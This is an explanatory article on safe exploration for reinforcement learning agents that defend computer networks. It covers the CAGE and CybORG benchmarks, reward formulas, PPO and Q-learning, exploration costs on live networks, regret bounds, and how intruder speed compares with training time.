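# Safe exploration for reinforcement learning agents in real-time cyber defense

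## How a reinforcement learning agent defends a network

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving a number that scores what follows. In autonomous cyber defense, the agent watches a computer network for signs of an intruder and repeatedly decides whether to investigate, clean a machine, cut off traffic or do nothing. Safe exploration is the problem of letting such an agent learn by trial and error without its errors doing more harm than the network's owner can accept. The action that removes an intruder from a server also makes the server unavailable to its users, and an agent at the start of its training has not yet learned when the disruption is justified.

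Security teams already automate part of this work with playbooks, fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine as soon as a known attack signature appears, without human involvement. A reinforcement learning defender would replace the playbook with a learned rule. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no such defender running in production. The evidence that one could work comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks, because nobody can train an agent against live intrusions on a working network.

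### The network in the experiments

Researchers usually test these agents in the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenges. TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, began this series of public competitions in August 2021. The challenges run on a program called CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym). Standen, Lucas and colleagues (*CybORG*, 2021) wanted a tool that could train agents quickly in simulation and then test them on emulated machines.

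Challenge 2, from April 2022, has become the common benchmark for a single defender. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a small enterprise network that supports a factory, with 13 hosts (machines) in three subnets. The first subnet has five user machines. The second has three enterprise servers and the host from which the defender acts. The third has three operational hosts and the operational server, on which the factory depends. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) explains that firewalls separate the subnets, so an intruder has to take over several machines in turn to reach the operational server.

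Each episode lasts 30, 50 or 100 steps and starts with the intruder holding root access (full administrative control) on one user machine, from which the defender can't evict it. The intruder then discovers the machines on a subnet, lists the services on one of them, exploits a weakness, escalates its privileges to root and, if it reaches the operational server, disrupts the service there. A script controls the intruder. The B_line script has prior information about the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. The Meander script starts without this information and tries to take every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. The Sleep script does nothing, which tests whether a defender can leave a healthy network alone.

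The defender picks one action per step. Monitor sweeps the whole network for alerts, while Analyse inspects one machine closely. A decoy action starts a fake service, and an intruder who attacks it wastes a move. Remove clears the intruder off a machine but fails if the intruder has root. Restore returns the machine to a clean state even if the intruder has root, but it interrupts whatever the machine was doing and wipes its decoys. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) takes the detail about decoys from the challenge's documentation and source code.

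The defender in Challenge 1 has 54 actions. Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, divide these into two actions without a target (Sleep and Monitor) and four that the defender can aim at any of the 13 hosts. One of the four, the decoy action Misinform, was added in an extended version that the Defence Science and Technology Group, an Australian government research agency, released in November 2021. Challenge 2 replaced Misinform with eight decoys that each imitate a particular service, which raised the total to 145 (11 targeted actions on 13 hosts, plus the two without a target). Neither challenge includes an action for isolating a host, a standard step in real incident response. The nearest equivalent is in Challenge 4, where a defender can block traffic between zones.

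### One step of the loop

Suppose the intruder has just exploited an enterprise server and gained an ordinary user's access. The intrusion detection system, software that looks for suspicious patterns of activity on machines and connections, raises an alarm. The defender receives the alarm as part of its observation, which in Challenge 2 is a string of 52 bits, four for each host. The defender's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, then selects one of the 145 actions.

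In each step of Challenge 2, the defender moves before the intruder, an order that Le and Stadler admit may look strange. This order makes timing important. If the defender chooses Remove immediately, the intruder loses the server. If it chooses Analyse, it learns whether the alarm was genuine, but the intruder can then escalate to root, which never fails in this simulator, and after that only Restore will work.

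Once both sides have moved, the simulator computes the reward. Kiely and colleagues give it as

R = −0.1 (H − 1) − V − B − 10 I

where H is the number of ordinary hosts on which the intruder has root, V is the same count for servers, B is 1 if the defender used Restore, and I is 1 if the intruder disrupted the operational server. The subtracted 1 excuses the foothold that the defender can't remove. Every term is a penalty, so a perfect episode scores zero.

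The agent loses one point for every step it leaves an intruder with root on an enterprise server, and may end up taking the ten-point loss. Restoring the server loses one point, once, even if the server was healthy and the restore gained nothing. The formula has no term for how many people couldn't work during the rebuild, or for how long. People chose these penalties, and the agent will learn whatever trade-off they imply. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 25 specialists, describes formulating a defence problem for reinforcement learning as the core difficulty of the field, ahead of choosing a learning algorithm.

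### The formal model

Researchers usually write the loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the notation of Hicks and colleagues it is a tuple (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ):

- S is the set of states. A state is the full truth about the network at one moment: which machines the intruder holds and with what privileges, which services are up, where the decoys are.
- A is the set of actions.
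- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the network moves from state s to state s′ after action a.
- R is the set of rewards the agent can receive.
- Ω is the set of observations, and O(o | s, a) is the probability of observation o given the state and the action.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the network got there.

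The agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a ten-point loss fifty steps after the next reward lowers the current return by about six points. The objective is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, E[Gₜ]. A value function estimates that return from a given situation onwards, so the agent can judge a move before its consequences arrive. This matters in network defense because a missed intrusion on a user machine may bring almost no penalty for twenty steps and then a penalty of ten points a step.

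The intruder and the ordinary users are part of the environment, so P depends on how they behave. A policy that is best against B_line may therefore not be best against another attacker. Kiely and colleagues found that trained defenders behaved differently depending on which script they faced. An intruder who changes tactics in response to the defender requires a different model, the Markov game, in which both sides choose their actions.

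### Why the defender sees alerts and not the intruder

The true state of a network is too large to use as a program's input. Hicks and colleagues point out that a single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of it. The agent instead receives a summary from detection software, which misses some attacks and raises some false alarms.

Detection systems miss some attacks and raise some false alerts. In Le and Stadler's model, an exploit that the detection system misses produces the same observation as a scan, so the defender sees a machine that has only been probed when an intruder is already inside it. In Challenge 4, simulated users set off a false alert in 1% of their actions, which can mean about fifty false alerts in a zone of ten machines over a 500-step episode. An agent that restored a machine at every alert would itself cause much of the disruption an intruder aims for.

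The defender can keep a probability for each possible state of the network, which researchers call a belief state. After each step, it works out which states could have followed from each earlier one, then gives more weight to those that better explain the new alerts. Doing this exactly is impractical for Challenge 2, which Le and Stadler estimate has on the order of 10³⁹ states. They instead used a particle filter, which keeps a sample of guesses about the state, runs each one forward in the simulator, and discards those that don't reproduce the alerts the defender received. Over 100 steps against Meander, their agent scored −11.56 on average, compared with −16.6 for CARDIFF, the top entry on the challenge's leaderboard. Against B_line the gap was smaller, with −12.82 for their agent and −13.76 for CARDIFF. These results compare whole methods, so they don't show how much of the gain came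 from the belief state. The filter also needs a simulator that behaves like the network, which Le and Stadler had because they tested their agent in the same simulator the filter used.

### How the policy improves

Value-based methods learn what each action is worth and then pick the best. The classic example is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

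Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the agent values restoring a certain server at −8. It restores the server, receives a reward of −1, and reaches a state where its best option is worth −2. With γ at 0.99, this experience gives a value of −1 + 0.99 × (−2) = −2.98, and with α at 0.1 the estimate moves from −8 to about −7.5. Many such updates produce a usable table. A real defender must use its observations in place of s, and 52 bits allow more than four quadrillion of them, so in practice a neural network replaces the table.

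Policy-gradient methods skip the table and adjust the policy directly. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the one that recurs throughout this field; in 2024 Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, found PPO methods at the top of the Challenge 2 results. A neural network takes in the observation and puts out a probability for every action, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. A second network estimates the value function. After a batch of steps the algorithm works out an advantage Â for each action, roughly how much better things went than the value network had predicted, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. It does so by raising the average of

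min( ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With ε at 0.2, an action that did well earns no further credit once it has become 20% more likely than it was. The clip keeps one lucky batch from rewriting the whole policy. It puts no limit on what the actions do to the network.

Drawing actions at random also lets a PPO agent explore, which means trying actions whose value is still uncertain to the agent in order to learn what they do. Thirteen of the 145 actions in Challenge 2 are Restores, so an untrained policy that gave every action the same chance would order a rebuild about once every eleven steps, regardless of the alerts.

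The two families also differ in whose experience they can use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2023) notes that Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that its estimates don't depend on the policy the agent is currently following. The correction above works equally well if an older version of the agent, or a human analyst, chose the action. PPO is on-policy, so it learns from what its current policy has just done and has to collect new experience after each update. The PPO agents that Martinez and colleagues trained collected 2,048 steps, made six passes over them and then discarded them. Against B_line in Challenge 2, plain PPO averaged −89.7 points per episode after 100,000 steps and −21.5 after 300,000 steps, or 3,000 staged intrusions of 100 steps each. The six strongest entries to the original competition lost roughly 11 to 14 points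 in the same setting.

### Several defenders at once

TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, released in February 2024, divides the defence among five agents. Four guard one security zone each, and the fifth guards a headquarters' three zones. No agent sees the whole network, and the agents can send each other only 8-bit messages. Since they share one reward, the formal model becomes a decentralised POMDP. The number of machines changes between episodes, so an agent can't memorise the layout.

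Simulated users work on every machine, and most of the reward now depends on them. The team loses points when a user can't work or can't reach a service, whether the intruder caused the outage or a defender did by restoring the machine. The penalties change with the mission. When a user's local work fails in an operational zone, the team loses one point in a quiet phase and ten when that zone's mission is active.

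Actions also take time. Analyse or placing a decoy takes two steps, Remove takes three and Restore takes five, and none can be cancelled. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator silently drops any order sent to a busy agent, but still deducts a point from the team's score if the order was a Restore. KEEP, one of the two published defenders that later work uses for comparison, checks whether its agents are busy before it gives an order. When Rice and colleagues switched that check off, KEEP's score fell by about 100 points per episode from its normal level of about −191, and almost all of the drop came from the penalty for Restores sent to busy agents.

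## What exploration costs on a live network

An exploring agent's bad choices lower its score in a simulator, but on a production network, the one an organisation works on, they can cut off a department or leave an intruder in place. The agent also needs attacks to learn from, and Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, warn that training a defender on a production network with live attacks running against it can significantly affect operations. The harm depends partly on how the agent decides what to try.

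### How agents explore

Under epsilon-greedy, the simplest exploration rule, the agent takes the action it currently rates best with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, used this rule with ε at 0.01 to train a small program that guesses which scripted intruder is attacking, so that the right specialist defender can take over. The program makes about 150 random guesses over 15,000 training steps, and each wrong guess loses one point in a simulator. If a Challenge 2 defender used the same rule to choose among its 145 actions, a random pick would be as likely to rebuild the operational server as to check the alerts.

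PPO training usually includes an entropy bonus, which keeps the agent's action probabilities from collapsing onto one favourite too early. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

entropy = − Σ π(a | o) log π(a | o)

The sum runs over all actions a, given the observation o. The entropy is zero if the agent always does the same thing and highest if every action is equally likely. The algorithm multiplies it by a small coefficient (0.01 in the agents that Martinez and colleagues trained) and adds it to the objective. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so a policy that monitors the network 90% of the time and restores the operational server 10% of the time has the same entropy as one with the two figures swapped. The agent has to learn from the reward which policy is better, and it gets that reward by trying both.

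Curiosity bonuses work differently, by rewarding surprise. In the version that Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, tested, a neural network predicts what the next state will look like after each action, and the agent earns a bonus equal to the prediction error. The agent then maximises

r = ηₑ rₑ + ηᵢ rᵢ

where rₑ is the ordinary reward, rᵢ is the bonus, and the two weights add up to 1. A second neural network tries to infer the agent's action from the states before and after it, which steers the predictor towards changes that the agent can cause. On a live network this could go badly wrong. If a server has never gone down, the predictor has never seen it go down, so the agent may well earn a large bonus for the first outage it causes.

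Curiosity doesn't reliably improve learning either. Foley and colleagues found that it improved training against B_line, whose direct route shows the defender little variety, but not against Meander, whose wandering already exposes the defender to more of the network.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) asked how to ensure that exploratory actions don't have negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. Their example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They pointed out that neither epsilon-greedy nor R-max, which assumes the best about anything untried, has a mechanism for avoiding danger. More sophisticated exploration might even be worse, because consistently following a bad plan can do more damage than acting at random.

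Engineers often dealt with the risks of exploration by hard-coding a few prohibitions. A robot helicopter, for instance, could override its learned policy and climb whenever it came too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew them all in advance. Network defense doesn't fit that description well, because isolating a server may be the right response to one alert but cause a needless outage after another.

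### What a wrong trial can do

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) traces an intrusion through a test network of eight virtual machines: two public web servers, a time server, a database server, an internal web server and three workstations. The intruder breaks into one of the public web servers, guesses a weak password on the time server, and gains root there by rewriting a script that runs automatically. The intruder then finds database credentials on the time server and uses them to copy the database's tables.

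Every five seconds, the defender can isolate a machine, reboot it, increase its logging, plant a decoy or wait. It sees alert counts rise, but each rise has a plausible innocent explanation. An administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that looks like reconnaissance, and a backup job connects to the time server while the intruder is also connected.

Isolating the public web server early would have stopped this attack, but it would also have dropped every active user session. If the alert had been false, users would have lost their sessions for nothing. Simulators differ in how they penalize this kind of mistake. *Defending the unknown* (Acuto, Maskell and D., 2023) describes the penalties in Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator than CybORG. The penalty for isolating a machine there is ten times the penalty for restoring it. Unlike in Challenge 2, the designer can also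 add a penalty for restoring a machine that was safe.

An agent that avoids all of this by doing nothing leaves the database open. The organisers of Challenge 2 published scores for four simple defenders, which Wolk and colleagues reproduce. These are average scores over episodes of 100 steps, where zero is perfect:

| Defender | Against B_line | Against Meander |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained with PPO | −30.19 | −22.21 |
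| Fixed rule that only restores | −184.34 | −192.63 |
| Random actions | −726.92 | −566.41 |
| No action at all | −1134.03 | −972.43 |

Doing nothing scored worst against both intruders, well below acting at random, so a ban on exploration doesn't make an untrained defender safe. But the scores in the table also depend on how the challenge weights different harms. A random defender orders about nine Restores in 100 steps, which accounts for only about nine of the 727 points it lost against B_line. Nearly all the rest is the penalty for what the intruder did. If the organisers had set a larger penalty for interrupting users, the gap between random action and inaction would have been smaller.

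Some harms don't appear in the scores. A reboot clears whatever the intruder kept only in memory, and a restore can overwrite the intruder's files. This helps evict the intruder, but investigators may need the same material to find out how the intruder got in and what was taken. Neither the Challenge 2 reward nor the one Du and Kiekintveld use penalizes lost evidence, so training on either doesn't teach an agent to preserve it.

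A defensive action can also alert the intruder. Du and Kiekintveld wrote two attack scripts to study this. The Avoidant attacker leaves a machine at the first sign of a decoy, while the Enticed attacker stays if the target is valuable enough. A decoy on the time server would have caught the Enticed attacker and scared off the Avoidant one.

It's debatable whether scaring an intruder off counts as harm. Du and Kiekintveld treat it as an easy success. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes work in which the defender instead keeps the intruder busy inside a decoy to learn about the attack, and tries to minimise the risk that the intruder detects the decoy. An intruder who now knows about the decoys might also come back by another route. Du and Kiekintveld's experiments can't measure that harm, because they leave out attackers who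 learn from the defender's behaviour.

The damage may also reach physical equipment. The factory in Challenge 2 depends on its operational server, yet the defender's penalty for restoring that server is no larger than for restoring an office workstation. An exploring agent would therefore treat rebuilding the factory's most important server as a low-penalty experiment. The simulator doesn't model the production line, so nothing in the agent's experience would correct this mistake.

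### Harm that outlasts the mistake

Huang and colleagues describe the damage from an attack with three quantities: M, the largest drop in the system's performance; T, the time until it recovers; and D, the gap that remains between its recovered and original performance. The same quantities can describe the damage from a defender's own mistakes. If an agent needlessly isolates a workstation and reconnects it ten minutes later, the harm is reversible, because M is small, T is ten minutes, and D is zero unless the user lost work.

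No later action can get stolen data back. Du and Kiekintveld compare their test network to that of Equifax, where intruders used one unpatched server to reach 48 internal databases and records on 147 million people. Wiped evidence is also gone for good unless someone copied it first, and an intruder who has recognised a decoy won't forget it.

An action can have lasting effects even if it is quickly reversed. One example, which did not involve a learning agent, is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike made to its defensive software in July 2024. According to the company's preliminary review, it released the update to Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then, machines that had received the update were crashing, and many couldn't stay up long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to repair those machines by hand, so recovery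 took far longer than the withdrawal. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices.

Harm can also build up over a series of actions that each look acceptable. Suppose a defender isolates one of the two public web servers in Du and Kiekintveld's network. If both servers host the same site, the other one can keep it running, but isolating that one too takes the site down. A limit that judges each action separately would allow both, since they are the same kind of action.

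The losses from inaction build up in the same way. A Challenge 2 defender that never acts loses about 39 points to Meander in a 30-step episode, only slightly more than the 33 that a random defender loses. In a 100-step episode, the inactive defender loses 972 points, about 25 times as many, because the intruder has time to reach the machines that matter. An agent trained only on short episodes could easily learn to treat waiting as nearly harmless.

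One remedy Amodei and colleagues discuss is to let an agent explore freely wherever it can recover from even the worst available action. Their example is a quadcopter flying high enough that someone could rescue it after a mistake. A network defense agent has more trouble knowing whether it could recover, because it can't see which machines the intruder controls, and the intruder keeps moving while the agent experiments.

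### Counting the cost

A fair measure of exploration cost has to cover the whole of training. The usual one is cumulative regret, the total difference between how well the agent did and how well it could have done:

Regret(K) = Σₖ₌₁ᴷ [ J(π*) − J(πₖ) ]

Here K is the number of training episodes, J(π) is the expected return of policy π over one episode, π* is the best policy, and πₖ is the policy the agent followed in episode k, including its random exploratory actions. An agent that followed π* from the first episode would have zero regret.

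Nobody has an exact π* for Challenge 2, so in practice a strong known defender has to stand in for it, which makes the total come out too low if a better policy exists. The best entry by Wolk and colleagues averaged −11.5 against B_line over 100 steps. Measured against that, the plain PPO agent that Martinez and colleagues trained was adding about 78 points of regret per episode after 100,000 training steps, and still 10 at the end of its training. (These are rough figures. Bates and colleagues note that the simulator received two bug fixes after the competition closed, so scores from different papers may not be strictly comparable.)

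Regret puts every kind of loss on one scale, so a large number of small outages can disappear into it. A separate measure counts how often the agent broke a stated limit:

N(K) = Σₖ Σₜ 1[ (sₜ, aₜ) ∈ U ]

U is the set of unsafe combinations of state and action, such as isolating a critical server that isn't compromised. The bracket equals 1 when the state and the agent's action at step t of episode k are in U, and 0 otherwise.

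This count is harder to obtain than it looks because the formula depends on the true state. A simulator records whether the server was compromised, but on a production network someone would have to investigate each case afterwards, and the agent may have wiped the evidence.

The number of violations also depends on what counts as an action. Rice and colleagues found that when Challenge 4 drops an order sent to a busy agent, its log records a Sleep instead of the order. Counting violations from the log would miss every dangerous order sent while the agent was busy. Executed actions are still the better measure of harm, since some orders never affect a machine, but counting orders shows more about what the policy would do if it had the chance.

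Regret and violations can rank defenders differently. The defender that never acts has the worst scores in the table above, yet it never isolates or restores a healthy machine. A good defender that restored one healthy server in every episode would add only about a point of regret each time (more if it needed that turn for something else), but over 3,000 episodes it would interrupt people's work 3,000 times.

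A good final score doesn't show how much an agent lost while it was learning. In Challenge 2, competitors trained their agents beforehand, and the organisers scored only the trained agents, averaging 1,000 episodes for each intruder and episode length, so losses during training didn't count. That's reasonable for a contest in a simulator, but an organisation that trained an agent on its own network would have to absorb those losses.

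An agent's final score leaves out the points it lost while learning, and learning curves from Martinez and colleagues show how large those losses can be. They trained one agent with plain PPO and another with PPO plus advice from a language model during training, both against B_line in Challenge 1. After 300,000 steps the two were close, with plain PPO at −25.9 and the advised agent at −22.3. But they had scored −122.9 and −86.7 after 50,000 steps, and −80.5 and −59.6 after 75,000. If the curves were roughly straight between those two points, plain PPO lost about 7,100 more points than the advised agent over those 250 episodes. At the final difference of 3.6 points per episode, losing that many more points would take nearly 2,000 episodes.

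Even these curves probably understate how poorly the agents performed during training. The agents sampled actions at random while training, but Martinez and colleagues switched this off for testing, as is normal practice. The scores therefore show how each agent would have performed at that stage if it had stopped exploring.

### An illustration with Restore

A simple calculation shows how many disruptive actions can come from a modest amount of exploration. The figures are illustrative and don't describe an actual training run. Suppose an epsilon-greedy defender trains in Challenge 2 with ε at 0.1, in episodes of 100 steps. It makes about ten random choices per episode. With 13 Restores among its 145 actions, the expected number of random Restores is

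100 × 0.1 × 13/145 ≈ 0.9 per episode

Over 3,000 episodes, the length of the training runs by Martinez and colleagues, the agent would order about 2,700 Restores by chance, and about 207 of them would hit the operational server. These counts exclude any Restores the agent chooses because it estimates they will help.

Bates and colleagues attribute the one-point penalty for each Restore to the disruption it causes ordinary users. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) identifies Restore as the only defender action in the challenge with its own penalty. All 2,700 random Restores would therefore subtract about 2,700 points, or 0.9 points per episode. The organisers' trained PPO defender lost about 30 points per episode against B_line, so someone watching the agent's average score could easily overlook the effect.

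If each step took five seconds on a real network, as in Du and Kiekintveld's test network, the 3,000 episodes would last about 17 days. The agent would order a random rebuild of one of its 13 machines about every nine minutes, and a single rebuild could well take longer than that.

Nyberg and Johnson (2024) note in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* that the challenge's evaluation leaves out the simulated users its scenario describes. A Restore in the simulator therefore interrupts nobody. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent trained without simulated users may learn to defend a network successfully while significantly disrupting its normal traffic.

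## Why fast learning, thorough exploration and readiness conflict

A network owner wants a defender that learns quickly, tries enough actions to find the good ones, and keeps the network operationally ready, meaning that services stay available and the defender can respond at any moment. Thorough exploration requires many trials, which slow learning, interrupt services and keep the defender busy. If the defender stops exploring to stay ready, it keeps any mistakes it has learned so far.

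### Convergence has no deadline

Q-learning, which corrects its estimate of an action's value after each trial, comes with a proof that the estimates eventually become right. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Adaptive Honeypot Engagement through Reinforcement Learning of Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, give the conditions. Write αₖ for the learning rate at the k-th trial of an action in a given state. The estimates converge with probability 1 if, for every pair of state and action,

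Σ αₖ = ∞ and Σ αₖ² < ∞,

and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The condition on the plain sum keeps the agent from settling too early. With a learning rate of 1/k², the sum would be only about 1.6, and the first result would keep half the weight in the estimate no matter how many results followed. The condition on the squares makes chance fluctuations average out. A fixed rate of 0.1 does not meet it, so the estimate keeps fluctuating. A rate of 1/k satisfies both conditions.

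The proof's requirement that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often should worry a network's owner, because it means restoring the operational server while it's healthy and doing nothing while an intruder has root on it. The proof also describes only the limit of endless training, so the estimates may still be badly wrong after any finite number of trials.

The proof also holds only if the agent sees the true state and the network responds with fixed probabilities. Neither is true for a defender that works from alerts. In addition, the proof covers only a table with a separate entry for each state and action, whereas a real defender needs a neural network.

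### How much any learner must lose

Results about regret, the total an agent loses compared with the best policy, are more informative about finite time. In 2010, Jaksch and colleagues proved a lower bound that applies to every learning algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) gives it as

E[Regret(T)] ≥ 0.015 √(D S A T)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and T the number of steps the agent has taken. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and regret here is the shortfall, over T steps, from the best long-run average reward. D is the diameter of the problem, which *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines as

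D = max over s, s′ of min over π of (expected steps from s to s′ under π)

The diameter D is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are hardest to travel between. The bound requires at least 10 states (S) and 10 actions (A), a diameter of at least 20 log_A S, and at least DSA steps.

Suppose a small network has 1,000 states, 145 actions and a diameter of 100 (illustrative figures). The bound applies from 14.5 million steps onwards, which takes about 2.3 years at one decision every five seconds. At that point it guarantees a loss of at least 217,500 points, or 1.5% of the most the agent could have earned. That loss is small, as is the constant 0.015. The bound's growth is more troubling, because each extra machine that can be either clean or compromised doubles the number of states, which raises the bound by about 41%.

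The proof uses a deliberately hard problem, which *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) revisits. Each attempt to leave a bad state succeeds with a small probability δ, and one action has slightly better odds than the others. The agent has to try every action many times to find the better one, and nearly every attempt fails. The diameter is roughly 1/δ, so the bound grows as success becomes rarer.

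This is a worst-case bound, so every algorithm must lose this much on some problem, but a particular network could be much easier. The bound cannot be much higher, because the UCRL-V algorithm in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) matches it up to logarithmic factors. A designer can expect a smaller loss only by knowing something about the network that rules out the hard cases.

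UCRL-V's guarantee also needs a finite diameter D, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time. Irreversible harm makes D infinite. For example, once an intruder has copied the customer records, the network can't return to its earlier state. This hardly comes up in the simulated challenges, because the simulator undoes every mistake by resetting the network after at most a few hundred steps.

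An agent also can't tell a state it will never reach from one it will reach very rarely. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example in which an action leads to a better region with probability ε. In the long run, the best policy earns 1 point per step if ε is positive, however small, and half a point if ε is zero, so an agent that doesn't know ε has to keep testing the action. When the diameter is infinite, no efficient learner can achieve logarithmic regret without prior knowledge.

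### A defender that learned in 400 steps

Huang and Zhu applied Q-learning to a security problem small enough for the learned values to fit in a table. Their simulated defender runs a honeynet, a group of decoy machines (honeypots) that copies the layout of a production system but has no legitimate users. The defender tries to keep an intruder in the decoys that reveal the most about the attack.

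The problem has 13 states. Eleven represent honeypots the intruder may be visiting, one represents the whole production system, and one represents an intruder who has left. At each honeypot, the defender can eject the intruder, only record what happens, or engage the intruder at a low or high level of interaction. In the production system, the defender can eject the intruder or try to lure the attack back into the honeynet. That makes 46 state-action pairs, excluding the state in which the intruder has left.

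An intruder may stay at one decoy for a short or a long time, so Huang and Zhu used a semi-Markov decision process, a model in which the time between decisions is random. The defender picks an action when the intruder arrives and sticks to it until the intruder moves on, since a change halfway might give the decoy away. The update has to allow for the length of the stay, τ:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r₁ + r₂ (1 − e^(−γτ)) / γ + e^(−γτ) max Q(s′, a′) ]

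Here r₁ is the immediate reward or cost of the action, and r₂ is the rate at which the defender gains information during the stay, less the running cost of the deception. Unlike the discount factor in Challenge 2, γ is a rate per unit of time and can exceed 1. The longer the intruder stays, the less the next state counts. (Huang and Zhu print a minus sign before the last term, but the value equation from which it follows has a plus.)

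They set the learning rate for the n-th visit to a pair at

α = k_c / (n − 1 + k_c)

where k_c is a positive constant. Every choice of k_c satisfies the two conditions on the sums, yet the choice has a large effect on how soon the estimates are usable. On the tenth visit, α is about 0.01 if k_c is 0.1, exactly 0.1 if k_c is 1, and about 0.92 if k_c is 100. Huang and Zhu found that a constant that is too small makes new experience count for almost nothing, so a wrong estimate can last a long time. One that is too large lets each new result throw the estimate around. The convergence proof can't help with this choice, since it covers good and bad constants alike.

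The demonstration run used k_c = 1 and ε = 0.2, so the defender acted at random in a fifth of its decisions. After 5,000 steps, ε was gradually reduced to zero. Across 100 runs of the simulation, the mean estimated value of the best action in one state, the production system, reached the theoretical value in about 400 steps, and the variance fell sharply.

Four hundred steps would give each of the 46 pairs fewer than nine trials if the defender spread them evenly. That is fast learning, but the 400-step figure describes the average of 100 runs for a single estimate, and any one run could still be well off. Each step is also one move by an intruder, who may leave before making 400 moves. Huang and Zhu note that a defender may need a group of similar attackers to collect enough experience.

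An intruder can cut the defender's learning short at any moment. *Strategic Learning for Active, Adaptive, and Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2019) therefore concludes that asymptotic convergence isn't critical for security, but a good enough estimate after a limited number of steps is. Some algorithms have guarantees for limited time, but E³, one that the paper considers, requires the number of remaining steps as an input, which the defender doesn't know.

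Exploring is also safer and easier in a honeynet than on a production network. A honeynet has no legitimate users whose work a bad action could interrupt, and anyone who touches a decoy is suspect, so the defender doesn't have to distinguish attacks from backups and health checks. Huang and Zhu assumed that the defender always sees which machine the intruder is on, which isn't true on a production network.

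Some risk remains even there, because an intruder can use a decoy as a stepping stone into the production system. Under the optimal policy, the intruder is in the honeynet with a long-run probability of 91%. Huang and Zhu accept a small chance of penetration in order to learn about the attack, but a bank or a hospital might not.

### Intruders move faster than agents learn

Du and Kiekintveld write that model-free methods, which include PPO and Q-learning, need millions of interactions to converge. At five seconds per step, the pace of the test network they built, a million steps would take about 58 days. The 300,000 steps that Martinez and colleagues used to train their PPO agents would take about 17 days at that pace, or 208 days if the defender waited a minute between decisions so that a reboot could finish. Training on parallel copies of the network would be faster, but an organisation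 has only one production network.

For Huang and colleagues, a timely response requires the defender to gather information and react before the attacker reaches the next stage. Security companies measure part of this interval as breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and the first move to another machine. In the intrusions CrowdStrike (2026) investigated, the average breakout time for criminal groups in 2025 was 29 minutes. The fastest was 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attackers began copying data out within four minutes.

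Some intruders are slow. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time, the time an intruder is inside before anyone notices, of 14 days for incidents the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. For espionage, the median was 122 days. The table converts these times into numbers of decisions, assuming one decision every five seconds.

| | Time | Decisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fastest breakout (CrowdStrike) | 27 seconds | 5 |
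| Data theft begins, one intrusion (CrowdStrike) | 4 minutes | 48 |
| Average criminal breakout (CrowdStrike) | 29 minutes | 348 |
| Median dwell time (Kutscher) | 14 days | 242,000 |
| PPO training run of 300,000 steps | 17 days | 300,000 |
| Median dwell time, espionage (Kutscher) | 122 days | 2.1 million |

An agent that started learning from scratch when an intruder arrived would make 348 decisions before an average breakout. The PPO agents of Martinez and colleagues collected 2,048 steps before each update. Collecting that many would take nearly three hours, so the intruder would have broken out long before the agent first updated its policy.

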